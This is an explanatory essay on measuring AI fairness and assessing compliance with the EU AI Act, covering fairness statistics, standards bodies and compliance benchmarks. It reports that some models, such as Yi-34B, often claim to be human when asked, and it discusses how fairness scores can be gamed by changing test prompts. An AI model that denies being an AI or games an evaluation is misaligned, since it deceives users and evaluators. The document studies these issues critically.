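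A court doesn't always need statistics to find that a rule disadvantages a group. A German rule gave preference to job applicants who had done military service. Only men had to serve, so the court could see without any figures that the rule put women at a disadvantage.

**A proven disadvantage can still be lawful.** The bank can defend its model by showing that it is a necessary and proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Judges have to weigh that defence against the harm.

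Courts and legislators should make these choices, because they involve political judgements about equality that a developer has no democratic authority to make for everyone else.

Someone must choose the groups, metric and threshold before an automated check can run. Wachter and colleagues conclude that software cannot determine whether a system breaks EU discrimination law and should not be used for that purpose. The same gap between two groups can have a different legal status depending on who is in them. EU directives forbid ethnic discrimination in goods and services, such as loans, but forbid age discrimination only at work. Many countries go further in their own laws.

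The argument is convincing against a product that promises to certify compliance with current law. It is less of an obstacle to future law, because a legislature has the authority to set a threshold. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that flexibility also has a drawback, since without a standard test, a developer who wants to discriminate can pick whichever metric makes the system look best.

They also think courts will need statistics more than they used to. An employee can notice that only men get promoted, but a borrower can't see the interest rates a website offered other people. Judges have often relied on intuition, which works poorly for patterns that people can't observe directly.

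Courts that do use statistics sometimes look only at the people a rule harms. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a company that has 100 white and ten black employees and harms all ten black employees. If the test is whether most of the people harmed are black, the company can pass by also harming ten white employees, and the smaller the minority, the less this test protects it.

### A statistic for judges

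Wachter and colleagues propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people accepted, but only among people who are alike in some relevant way. If *R* stands for what these people have in common, there is a disparity when

*D*(*R*) > *A*(*R*)

where *D*(*R*) is the protected group's share of the people with *R* who were refused and *A*(*R*) is its share of those who were accepted.

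Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s show how a test for bias can give a different result after adjusting for department. Across six departments, about 44% of male applicants got in, but only 30% of female applicants. Women made up 46% of the people rejected and 32% of those admitted, which looks like strong evidence of bias against them. But department A admitted 62% of men and 82% of women, and department F admitted only about 6% of men and 7% of women. Only 108 women applied to department A, while 341 applied to department F. After adjusting for department, women made up 40% of the people rejected and 42% of those admitted, a slight advantage for women.

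The statistic has no threshold for passing. It gives judges, regulators and claimants the same description of a gap, and the court then decides whether the gap is legal. The most important decision is what to adjust for. Adjusting for department is reasonable if applicants chose freely, but it would hide discrimination if the university had restricted places in the departments that women preferred. A bank that adjusts for income treats income as a fair reason for refusal, even if group B earns less because employers discriminate. Wachter and colleagues want courts to choose these factors. They also warn against searching every possible combination, because some will show a gap by chance.

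*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compared fairness metrics with the reasoning of the European Court of Justice and found that both often leave their moral assumptions unstated. A judge who rejects an engineer's metric therefore still has to explain what equality requires in the case.

### Whether a fairness metric measures fairness

All the calculations so far depend on the assumption that the data records what matters. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, trace many of the harms blamed on algorithms to a mismatch between an idea and the number used to measure it. For example, some US health programmes offer extra help to patients with the greatest needs, and choose them using software that predicts their future costs. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care.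 In one system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

This weakens the exception for perfect prediction. A model that predicted every patient's costs exactly would satisfy all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions for costs, and would still overlook Black patients who needed help. COMPAS has a similar problem because it counts new arrests, and police may arrest innocent people and miss guilty ones.

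At the bank, whether someone "would repay" depends partly on the loan, even though it looks like a more solid measure. If the bank charges group B higher interest, more of that group's borrowers will default, and the bank will have partly caused the group's low base rate. None of the three tests would reveal this.

Jacobs and Wallach borrow two questions from the social sciences. The first is whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. A scoring system for US teachers failed this test when it gave an experienced teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The second is whether the measure is valid, meaning that it captures the intended idea. They divide validity into seven aspects, which the table applies to a bank that measures fairness by the gap in approval rates between groups at each branch.

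| Aspect of validity | What it asks | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Are the results plausible? | Does a branch that refuses everyone in group B get a bad result? |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole idea and nothing else? | It leaves out interest rates and rude staff |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same idea? | Do test customers find unequal treatment at the same branches? |
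| Discriminant | Does it pick up things it shouldn't? | Does the gap grow just because a branch attracts more students? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't use? | Do branches with large gaps lose more discrimination cases? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people already know? | Does the gap shrink when the bank drops a discriminatory rule? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Do managers shrink the gap by talking weak applicants in group B out of applying? |

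No measure will do well on every row, and Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. Fairness is especially difficult to measure because people disagree about what it is. ProPublica and Northpointe each chose a metric that matched their own idea of fairness, so more data would not have settled their dispute. Jacobs and Wallach mainly object to presenting such a choice as technical, which leaves out defendants and borrowers who can't follow the formulas but could easily discuss the values involved.

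### What a test of the model leaves out

Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of a social arrangement, such as a court or a lending business, and not of the software it uses. They describe five mistakes, which they call traps.

The framing trap is testing the model while ignoring the people who act on its output. Judges, for example, don't always follow risk scores. Suppose the bank's loan officers accept all the model's approvals in group A but turn down a quarter of those in group B. Group B's true positive rate falls from 80% to 60% and its false positive rate from 20% to 15%. The bank's final decisions then fail equalised odds, even though the model still passes.

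Engineers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a fairness method from one setting in another. A correction designed for hiring may be wrong for bail, and even two courts may have different problems. Tailoring a method to each setting goes against programmers' training to write code that works anywhere.

The formalism trap is to expect a formula to capture everything people mean by fairness. For example, firing a woman because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal. The outcome in the data is the same in both cases, so formulas that compare outcomes don't capture a distinction the law depends on.

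The other two are the ripple effect trap, which concerns how a new system changes the behaviour of people around it, and the solutionism trap. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* describes the solutionism trap as failing to see that the best solution "may not involve technology". For example, the bank might help group B more by offering smaller first loans than by adjusting its model.

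Testing the model alone is still useful because it can reveal a serious fault early, when it is easy to fix. But the bank should repeat the test on its final decisions, including the officers' changes.

### What toolkit users had trouble with

Toolkits such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn calculate these metrics in a few lines of code, but users still have the harder job of choosing one. In one early study of how well the toolkits helped, *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (Lee, 2021), Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six toolkits and asked practitioners what they needed in commercial projects. Lee and Singh found several gaps between the toolkits and those needs.

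For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to think aloud while they used AI Fairness 360 or Fairlearn, and then surveyed 56 others. They recommended that toolkits do more to help practitioners relate fairness to their own product, explain it to colleagues and work on it together, since calculation was not the main difficulty.

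These studies are small and describe toolkits as they were several years ago. Later research suggests that more tools haven't solved the problem. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) found 50 fairness projects on GitHub, some much better maintained than others. A company that builds its checks on a poorly maintained project may have to repair it or start again.

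### Testing a chatbot that makes no decision

The three tests need a decision to count, and a chatbot that only gives advice makes none. Researchers have tried several ways round this.

One approach is to have the model make decisions. *FairLens* (2026) tests eight models that can read images as well as text, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.2, on cases from hiring, law and healthcare. Some questions are multiple choice, and *FairLens* uses the answers to calculate a demographic parity gap. For free-text answers, another language model picks out the opinions and flags any that show bias based on a person's appearance. The bias rate is the share of answers flagged. The two measures can give different results because a model might choose men and women equally often for a job and still describe the women in stereotypes.

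Another method keeps an ordinary conversation the same and changes only who the person is. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that writes prompts identical except for the group they mention, then compares the replies. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) used paired prompts to study how GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 treat different users when all of them get an answer. Its tests date from around New Year 2026, when both models were already old, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

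Testers who use paired prompts must decide which differences between the replies matter. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares the meaning of replies instead of their exact words, and uses realistic requests, such as help with a résumé or ideas for dinner. A chatbot's replies also vary at random, even when the prompt is the same. If two replies to the same prompt share 85% of their advice on average, and replies to prompts about different groups share 84%, the tester has found very little difference between the groups. Some differences are also correct. A chatbot that gave a man and a woman identical advice about cancer screening would do well on a test of equal treatment but could harm one of them.

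Evaluators can easily overlook refusals, even though they are simple to count. Suppose a chatbot declines 8% of questions from users who mention that they are Muslim and 2% of the same questions from others. A bias score based only on the chatbot's answers would miss this difference. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate generative models, treats refusals and evasive replies as a form of unequal access. It also reports that different evaluation methods can give opposite fairness verdicts on the same model. A developer could therefore announce an improvement after changing only the test prompts.

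*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tries to avoid such arbitrary choices. Its researchers tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with questions from three fairness benchmarks. They didn't show the models a list of possible answers, because they could have formatted it in ten equally reasonable ways. They asked each model for its reasons before its conclusion, and looked at whether it kept to its position and how receptive it was to its peers' positions. These patterns were stable across the three benchmarks, which is encouraging for reliability. But a model that holds firmly to an unfair view is also stable, so showing that the patterns are a valid measure of fairness would take separate evidence.

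The language models that score free text also need checking. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's questions to these judges. A judge might flag any answer that mentions race, including one that warns a user about housing discrimination. The bias rate would then partly measure how often race comes up, and a developer could lower it by training the chatbot to avoid the subject.

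*Position* says its concerns would be less urgent if large studies found that verdicts stay the same across different prompts, settings and scoring methods, and that refusals don't affect some groups more than others. Meanwhile, a buyer who sees a fairness score for a chatbot should ask which prompts produced it, how often the chatbot refused each group, and who or what judged the answers.

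## Technical standards and certification

The EU has turned several of its expert group's 2019 principles into legal duties, and standards bodies are now specifying what those duties involve. The table shows how one of the group's seven requirements, human oversight, carries through from the guidelines to the invented bank's loan model.

| Stage | Who acts | What happens to human oversight | Force |
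|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics guidelines, 2019 | The expert group | People should be able to oversee AI | Voluntary |
| AI Act, 2024 | The EU's legislators | Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | Binding, for loan models from December 2027 |
| Request for standards, 2023 and 2025 | The European Commission | It asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the technical details | None for developers |
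| Standard, still in development | CEN and CENELEC | It might specify what a loan officer must see before accepting a score | Voluntary |
| Citation in the EU's Official Journal | The Commission | The law presumes that a system meeting the standard meets the duty | Voluntary, but legally valuable |

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. Their standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the Official Journal, a product that meets it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law (the "presumption of conformity"). A developer who ignores the standard can still comply, but has to prove it some other way and can't be sure that a regulator will agree.

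Since 1985, the EU has put only "essential requirements" in its laws and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For example, EU law forbids toys for small children that have parts they could choke on, and a standard gives the dimensions of a cylinder that no loose part may fit inside.

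For AI systems, standards matter mainly at the high-risk level, the second of the AI Act's four levels of risk. High-risk systems have the most detailed duties and are the only ones for which the European Commission has requested standards. They include systems that sort job applications, score borrowers or assist in robotic surgery. The Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices at the level above, including social scoring. Limited-risk systems mostly have transparency duties, and the Act sets no rules for the rest.

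### More than three years for one standard

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a revised one of August 2025. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together.

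CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedure. Normally, they put a draft out for public comment and their members hold a formal vote before publication. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes measures from October 2025 that let small groups finish the drafts and allow publication without the formal vote. This saves time but removes one of the members' chances to object.

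Legislators also postponed the duties themselves, partly because the standards were late. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the start date for listed high-risk uses, such as loan scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Someone denied a loan by a faulty model in early 2027 will therefore have to rely on older laws.

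The first standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A week later it was still the only harmonised standard under the Act. BSI, the UK's national standards body, had told customers on 23 July in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that the standard provided a presumption of conformity, but that presumption began only with the October citation.

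By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers of these models to the Code of Practice, but following the Code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### What a management certificate tells a buyer

EN 18286 is a management-system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation works rather than for its products. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for public comment, covers a developer's strategy for complying with the law, staff competence, data management, testing, suppliers, changes to a system and the reporting of serious incidents. Developers set their own measurable "quality objectives" for meeting their legal duties.

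Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, offer the bank a loan model, and both have a certificate for EN 18286. Before every release, each company measures the gap in approval rates between men and women and compares it with a limit that its managers have approved. Alder's model has a gap of 2 percentage points against a limit of 3, and Birch's has a gap of 11 against a limit of 12, so both companies have followed their procedures. But if 10,000 women apply, Alder's model will approve about 200 fewer of them than it would at the men's rate, and Birch's about 1,100 fewer.

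An auditor might still challenge Birch's 12-point limit. The draft distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system meets a specified requirement, from validation, which also confirms that the requirement is adequate for the system's purpose. Birch's model passes verification, but the limit may not be adequate for lending. The auditor would have to judge that alone, because a standard written for every industry can hardly include a figure for loan approvals.

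A product standard for loan models could require developers to test a model on 10,000 recent applications and allow a gap of no more than 5 points. Birch would fail that test. The standards body would then have made a choice that Wachter and colleagues want to leave to courts and legislators.

| The bank's question | What the certificate tells it | What else it should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the certificate cover this model? | Only if the model is within the stated scope | The scope, in writing |
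| Is someone responsible for the model? | Yes, the developer has assigned roles | Whether that person can delay a release |
| Will the developer report serious faults? | It has a procedure for doing so | Records of how it handled the last one |
| What happens when the model changes? | There is a procedure for changes | Test results for the current version |
| How often is the model wrong? | Nothing | Error rates on applicants like the bank's own |
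| Does it treat groups fairly? | The developer has a process for addressing risks to fundamental rights | The gap, the limit and the reasons for the limit |

The bank should also find out who did the audit. The draft's definition of an audit includes a company's audit of itself, so a claim to "conform to EN 18286" may be based only on the developer's own audit. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of most listed high-risk systems, including loan models, assess their own compliance without an outside body.

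The presumption of conformity is also narrow. EN 18286 corresponds mainly to Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A developer who follows it still has to show that the model is accurate and robust enough, and the standards for that aren't ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard one of the first building blocks for putting the Act into practice, though it also says that "This standard changes everything". Researchers have tried to assess compliance more directly, with benchmarks such as COMPL-AI and AIReg-Bench.

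Still, the bank has good reason to ask for a management certificate as well as a test result. A test covers only one version of a model, and a developer with sound procedures should be more likely to notice when a later update makes the model worse.

### Why an international certificate was not enough

Companies could already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard published in 2023 for organisations that develop or use AI. The European Commission considered adopting it for Article 17 of the AI Act, which would have saved the EU years of work, but ruled it unsuitable because its objective and understanding of risk differed from the Act's.

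ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company can apply to its own goals. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. If a model wrongly refuses loans to poor applicants, who rarely sue, the developer might consider this a small risk to its business, although it is a serious one for the applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 does ask organisations to assess how their systems affect people, but a certificate gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A certified company can probably reuse much of its paperwork for EN 18286, since the draft has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

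The draft of EN 18286 also defines quality unusually, as compliance with the AI Act. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a chatbot company can't raise its quality by warning users to expect mistakes, but a lender that makes ruinous loans could have an excellent quality management system, provided the loans are legal.

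Later standards may cover products in more detail. The Commission reviews the AI standards against a checklist, under which requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. Tests should be reproducible, and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. EN 18286 fits the checklist badly because the draft has separate clauses on competence and resources, but a standard for Article 17 has to be about the company. That reason doesn't apply to standards on accuracy or robustness, though they could still specify how to measure accuracy and leave the threshold to each developer.

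### The case for technical committees

National standards bodies appoint the experts who write the AI standards in JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission's main argument for this arrangement is that turning a legal duty into a technical specification takes people who know how the systems work. Companies are also the main users of the standards, so they can tell whether a requirement is practical.

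The process seeks consensus and involves more than industry. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. An organisation for small businesses leads its working group. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work as non-voting observers, and the Commission reviews every standard before citing it. National governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards.

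The AI Act is a poor example of standards committees keeping up with technology better than legislators, as supporters of standards often say they can. Legislators published the Act in July 2024, about three years after the Commission proposed it in 2021, while the first standard took almost three and a half years from request to citation, even with the shortened procedure. Across all industries, a European standard takes six years on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU strengthens standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). A better argument for standards is that parliaments don't have the time or knowledge to write dozens of detailed technical texts and keep them up to date.

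If the standards are late or inadequate, the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

### The case against them

Critics object that many of the committee's decisions aren't technical. Suppose JTC 21 has to decide how long a loan officer should spend reviewing each application that a model refuses. Engineers can measure how many more wrongful refusals officers catch in ten minutes than in two, but they have no special authority to decide whether catching them is worth the cost of the extra eight minutes. In the letter that opened her inquiry, the European Ombudsman made the general point that standards involve wider discretionary choices as well as technical ones.

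This problem is worse for AI than it was for toys. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in a letter to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, that harmonised standards had never before explicitly addressed fundamental rights. People disagree about what counts as discrimination, while they largely agree that a child shouldn't choke on a toy.

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. The Commission replies that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts, according to a 2025 questionnaire. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. An "independent" could be a consultant with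 industry clients. A head count is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay several people to attend every meeting. ANEC gets an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU, which has to cover all its work on standards, and the environmental organisation ECOS seems only to monitor the AI work.

The Commission is right that strict rules on conflicts of interest would exclude engineers whose employers sell AI, but the committee could require these engineers to name their employers and still draw on their expertise. Instead, the committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent, unless the information is in the official minutes. Working documents also stay within the standards bodies.

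**Paid access.** Standards bodies fund their work partly by selling the texts of standards. Germany's DIN (2026) charged at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286 while inviting the public to comment on it. The Greek standards body put the draft online for free, but a borrowers' association shouldn't have to search foreign websites to find out what a lender's software has to do.

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in reading the law can override the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards it has cited, but argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, which have no legal effect. That may be correct in law, but it means that people are guaranteed access to a standard only after the committee has made the choices they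 might have wanted to influence.

### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September and decided the case on 25 November 2026.

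Anjinho found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that transparency is important for any measure that plays a key role in implementing EU law, and suggested several ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

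Both sides can claim some success, but the Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding, so neither the Commission nor the standards bodies have to act on them. The inquiry may have had more effect while it was under way. In January 2025 the Commission wrote that it was not responsible for the content of standards or for how the standards bodies produce them. In its reply to Anjinho, it still left the technical content to those bodies but accepted responsibility for monitoring the process in detail.

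In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would provide free access to standards developed under EU law, strengthen the duty to include civil society and small companies, and add transparency requirements. It also aims to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. These aims may conflict, because wider consultation takes time. Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on the text.

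### The voluntary US route

The United States has no general AI law to which it could attach such standards. President Trump and leading AI companies instead signed a set of voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

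Internal controls concern how a company works, so these standards will probably resemble EN 18286 more than a product standard. Because of the order of the deadlines, auditors may spend the first month with nothing to compare a company with except its own policies, much as Birch's auditor had only Birch's 12-point limit. The companies also choose their auditors, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient.

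The US route is much faster, with minimum standards due four months after the signing if everyone keeps to the timetable. It is also much narrower. It covers six very large companies, whereas the AI Act covers anyone who sells a high-risk system in the EU, including a small firm that sells loan models to banks.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a developer that fails to meet its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment mainly risks its reputation and its relationship with the government, but it might also be held liable for deceiving customers if it told them it was keeping the commitment.

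## Benchmarks and language models as judges of legal compliance

Most of the standards that will spell out the EU AI Act's duties aren't ready, but companies already want to know whether their systems would comply. Manual assessment by lawyers and engineers is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried two ways to automate it. One is to test a language model on a large set of questions chosen to match the law. The other is to have a language model read a developer's technical documents and judge whether the system they describe complies.

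### From the AI Act to a set of tests

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They work at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems for businesses. They began with six principles in the Act's preamble, which are based on the expert group's seven requirements of 2019. They left out the seventh, accountability, because the preamble mentions it without defining it. They then collected the legal duties under each principle, restated them as technical requirements for a language model, and chose existing benchmarks to measure each requirement.

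This produced 18 technical requirements, but only 11 had a score after the researchers tested 12 language models. Of the other seven, two had no usable test, four call for a form or a summary instead, and one concerns training data that the researchers couldn't see. The table shows the outcome for five of the law's demands.

| What the Act asks for | What COMPL-AI measures | Scores in 2024 (1 is best) |
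|---|---|---|
| People can control and oversee the system | Nothing | None |
| People know they are dealing with an AI | Whether the model denies being human | 0.36 to 1.00 |
| The deployer can interpret the output | Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| The developer provides information that helps explain the output | Nothing | None |
| AI-generated text carries a mark that software can detect | Whether a detector recognises the model's text | 0 for every model |

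Guldimann and colleagues set no technical requirement for human oversight because they consider it a matter for the whole system and the society around it. That makes sense for the invented bank's loan model, where oversight depends on whether the loan officer has enough time and authority. It makes less sense for an AI agent, because whether an agent stops when its user tells it to depends partly on the model and could be tested. Since human oversight has no test, it doesn't affect the overall score, and the top-ranked model could still end up in a product that nobody can switch off.

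The framework lists a requirement called corrigibility. In AI safety research, a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The Act applies the term to outcomes. When legislators or officials reconsider which uses count as high-risk, one factor is how easily people can correct or reverse the result. An unnecessary amputation, unlike a refused loan application, can't be reversed. Guldimann and colleagues found no clear technical definition of corrigibility and no benchmark for it.

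Disclosure was easier to test. The researchers used ChatGPT to write 74 yes/no questions, some straightforward and some misleading, such as "Can you verify your human status?" The correct answer is always no. Claude 3 Opus and two Llama models answered every question correctly, while Yi-34B answered only about 27 correctly. A chatbot with that score will often claim to be human.

A perfect score proves less, because a model that answers "no" to everything would also get one. The set contains no question, such as "Are you an AI?", whose correct answer is "yes". The test also covers only people who ask. Someone who talks to the bank's assistant without asking may never learn that it is an AI, and a notice at the top of the chat window would help them more than a better model would.

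For **interpretability**, the researchers measured something else. Methods for examining the inner workings of a large model didn't scale well enough for realistic use, so they tested calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

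Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them (80%) right. It gives another 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, so the model's stated confidence is off by six percentage points on average.

A loan officer can use a well-calibrated model's confidence scores to decide when to double-check an answer, but not to learn which facts about the applicant led to it. For example, a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't explain any of its answers. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that calibration misses parts of interpretability, and they found no adequate tool for explainability. A language model will write an explanation when asked, but such explanations are often unreliable.

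### What an overall score of 0.84 meant

GPT-4 Turbo came first with an overall score of 0.84, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 0.82. Mistral-7B and Llama 2-7B came last with 0.72. These models are long out of date, but the scoring method is still instructive.

COMPL-AI gave GPT-4 Turbo a transparency score of 0.71, the average of 0.89 for capabilities, 0.98 for calibration, 0.97 for disclosure and 0 for lacking a watermark. The capabilities score comes from tests of general knowledge, reasoning and programming. The EU AI Act requires developers to tell others what a model can and can't do, and test results are part of that information. But COMPL-AI scores how well the model did on the tests, not whether the developer reported the results. If GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.48 on them, as Llama 2-7B did, its transparency score would have fallen to 0.61, even though OpenAI had disclosed exactly as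 much.

*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (Ivanov and Penchev, 2024) matches benchmarks to principles even more loosely. It labels GPQA, a set of 448 very hard science questions, as relevant to both transparency and fairness. A company could use that label to present a good score on these questions as progress against discrimination.

Some COMPL-AI tests gave every model the same result. To test privacy, the researchers took names and email addresses from a public dataset, prompted each model with "The email address of" and a name, and checked whether it supplied the right address. All 12 models got full marks for privacy. Guldimann and colleagues attribute this to the test, because they didn't know whose details were in each model's training data. The invented chatbot company wants to be sure its product reveals no personal addresses. It would learn almost nothing from this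 score, which still raises the average.

No model scored higher than 0.63 for fairness, and one scored 0.37. These low scores come mainly from a test in which a model recommends 20 films by a given director, first to an unspecified user and then to one with a stated religion, age or other characteristic. The score is the number of films on both lists divided by the number on either. If the lists share 15 films, the score is 15/25 = 0.6, and if they share ten, it is 10/30 = 0.33. A low score could come from stereotyping or from random variation in the model's suggestions.

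Guldimann and colleagues concluded, without relying on the benchmarks, that none of the 12 models complied with the Act, mainly because the developers hadn't published enough about their training and data. They say they can't translate a benchmark score into a statement about compliance without official thresholds.

LatticeFlow AI was less careful when it used the framework for publicity. Its *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports results for two small models that DeepSeek made from models by Meta and Alibaba. The DeepSeek models ranked last for cybersecurity and below average for bias, but did well at avoiding toxic text. They were also more biased and easier to hijack than the models they were made from, a warning for anyone who adapts a model and relies on the original's test results. But ranking last doesn't show a legal "compliance gap", because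 some model would rank last even if all of them complied.

A second version of COMPL-AI was in progress by March 2026. It runs on the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a free framework for evaluating language models. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI* page warns that scores from the two versions aren't comparable, even for the same benchmark, partly because some tests now use a model's written answer instead of the probabilities it assigns to the options. The new list has no tests for privacy, copyright or watermarks, and still has none for human oversight. Dropping a privacy test that every model passes is an improvement, but privacy will go untested until someone writes a better one.

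### A language model reads the paperwork

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) studied the second approach in *AIReg-Bench*. Hardly any real technical documentation under the Act is public, so they used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate 120 fictional excerpts. These describe high-risk systems for eight uses, including credit scoring, job applications and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt covers one of five articles of the Act, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, or accuracy and security. The researchers aimed to make a third of the excerpts compliant and to include subtle violations in the rest.

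Six people with legal training, from a law student to qualified attorneys, scored the excerpts. For each excerpt, three of them rated the probability that the system complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ten language models then received the same excerpts and very similar instructions, but only the humans could look things up. The researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores.

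Their main measure of agreement was weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily, here by squaring the difference between two scores. Suppose the experts give five documents a 1 and five a 5. A model agrees on eight of them but gives a 2 instead of a 1 and a 3 instead of a 5. The squared differences are 1 and 4, which average 0.5 across the ten documents. The disagreement expected by chance is 7.3, the average squared difference when every expert score is paired with every model score. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/7.3 = 0.93. If the model's only mistake had been to give a 5 instead of a 1, kappa would have been 0.80. One serious error therefore lowers kappa more than two small ones, which makes sense when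 the serious error is approving an illegal system.

The table gives the results for four of the ten models.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the median | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was within one point of the median for all but seven excerpts. Newer models may well do better. The direction of the errors also matters. o3 mini often rated systems as more compliant than lawyers did, so a company that relied on it might put an unlawful product on the market. Gemini 2.5 Pro erred mostly on the side of caution, which might create some unnecessary work for the company.

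Marino and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o stricter by asking for "harsh but fair" scores. Its scores had averaged 0.46 points above the experts', and the new instruction reduced this difference to 0.13. But its typical error increased from 0.56 to 0.64 points, so the model gave lower scores without getting better at telling good documents from bad ones.

### Agreement with the median is not correctness

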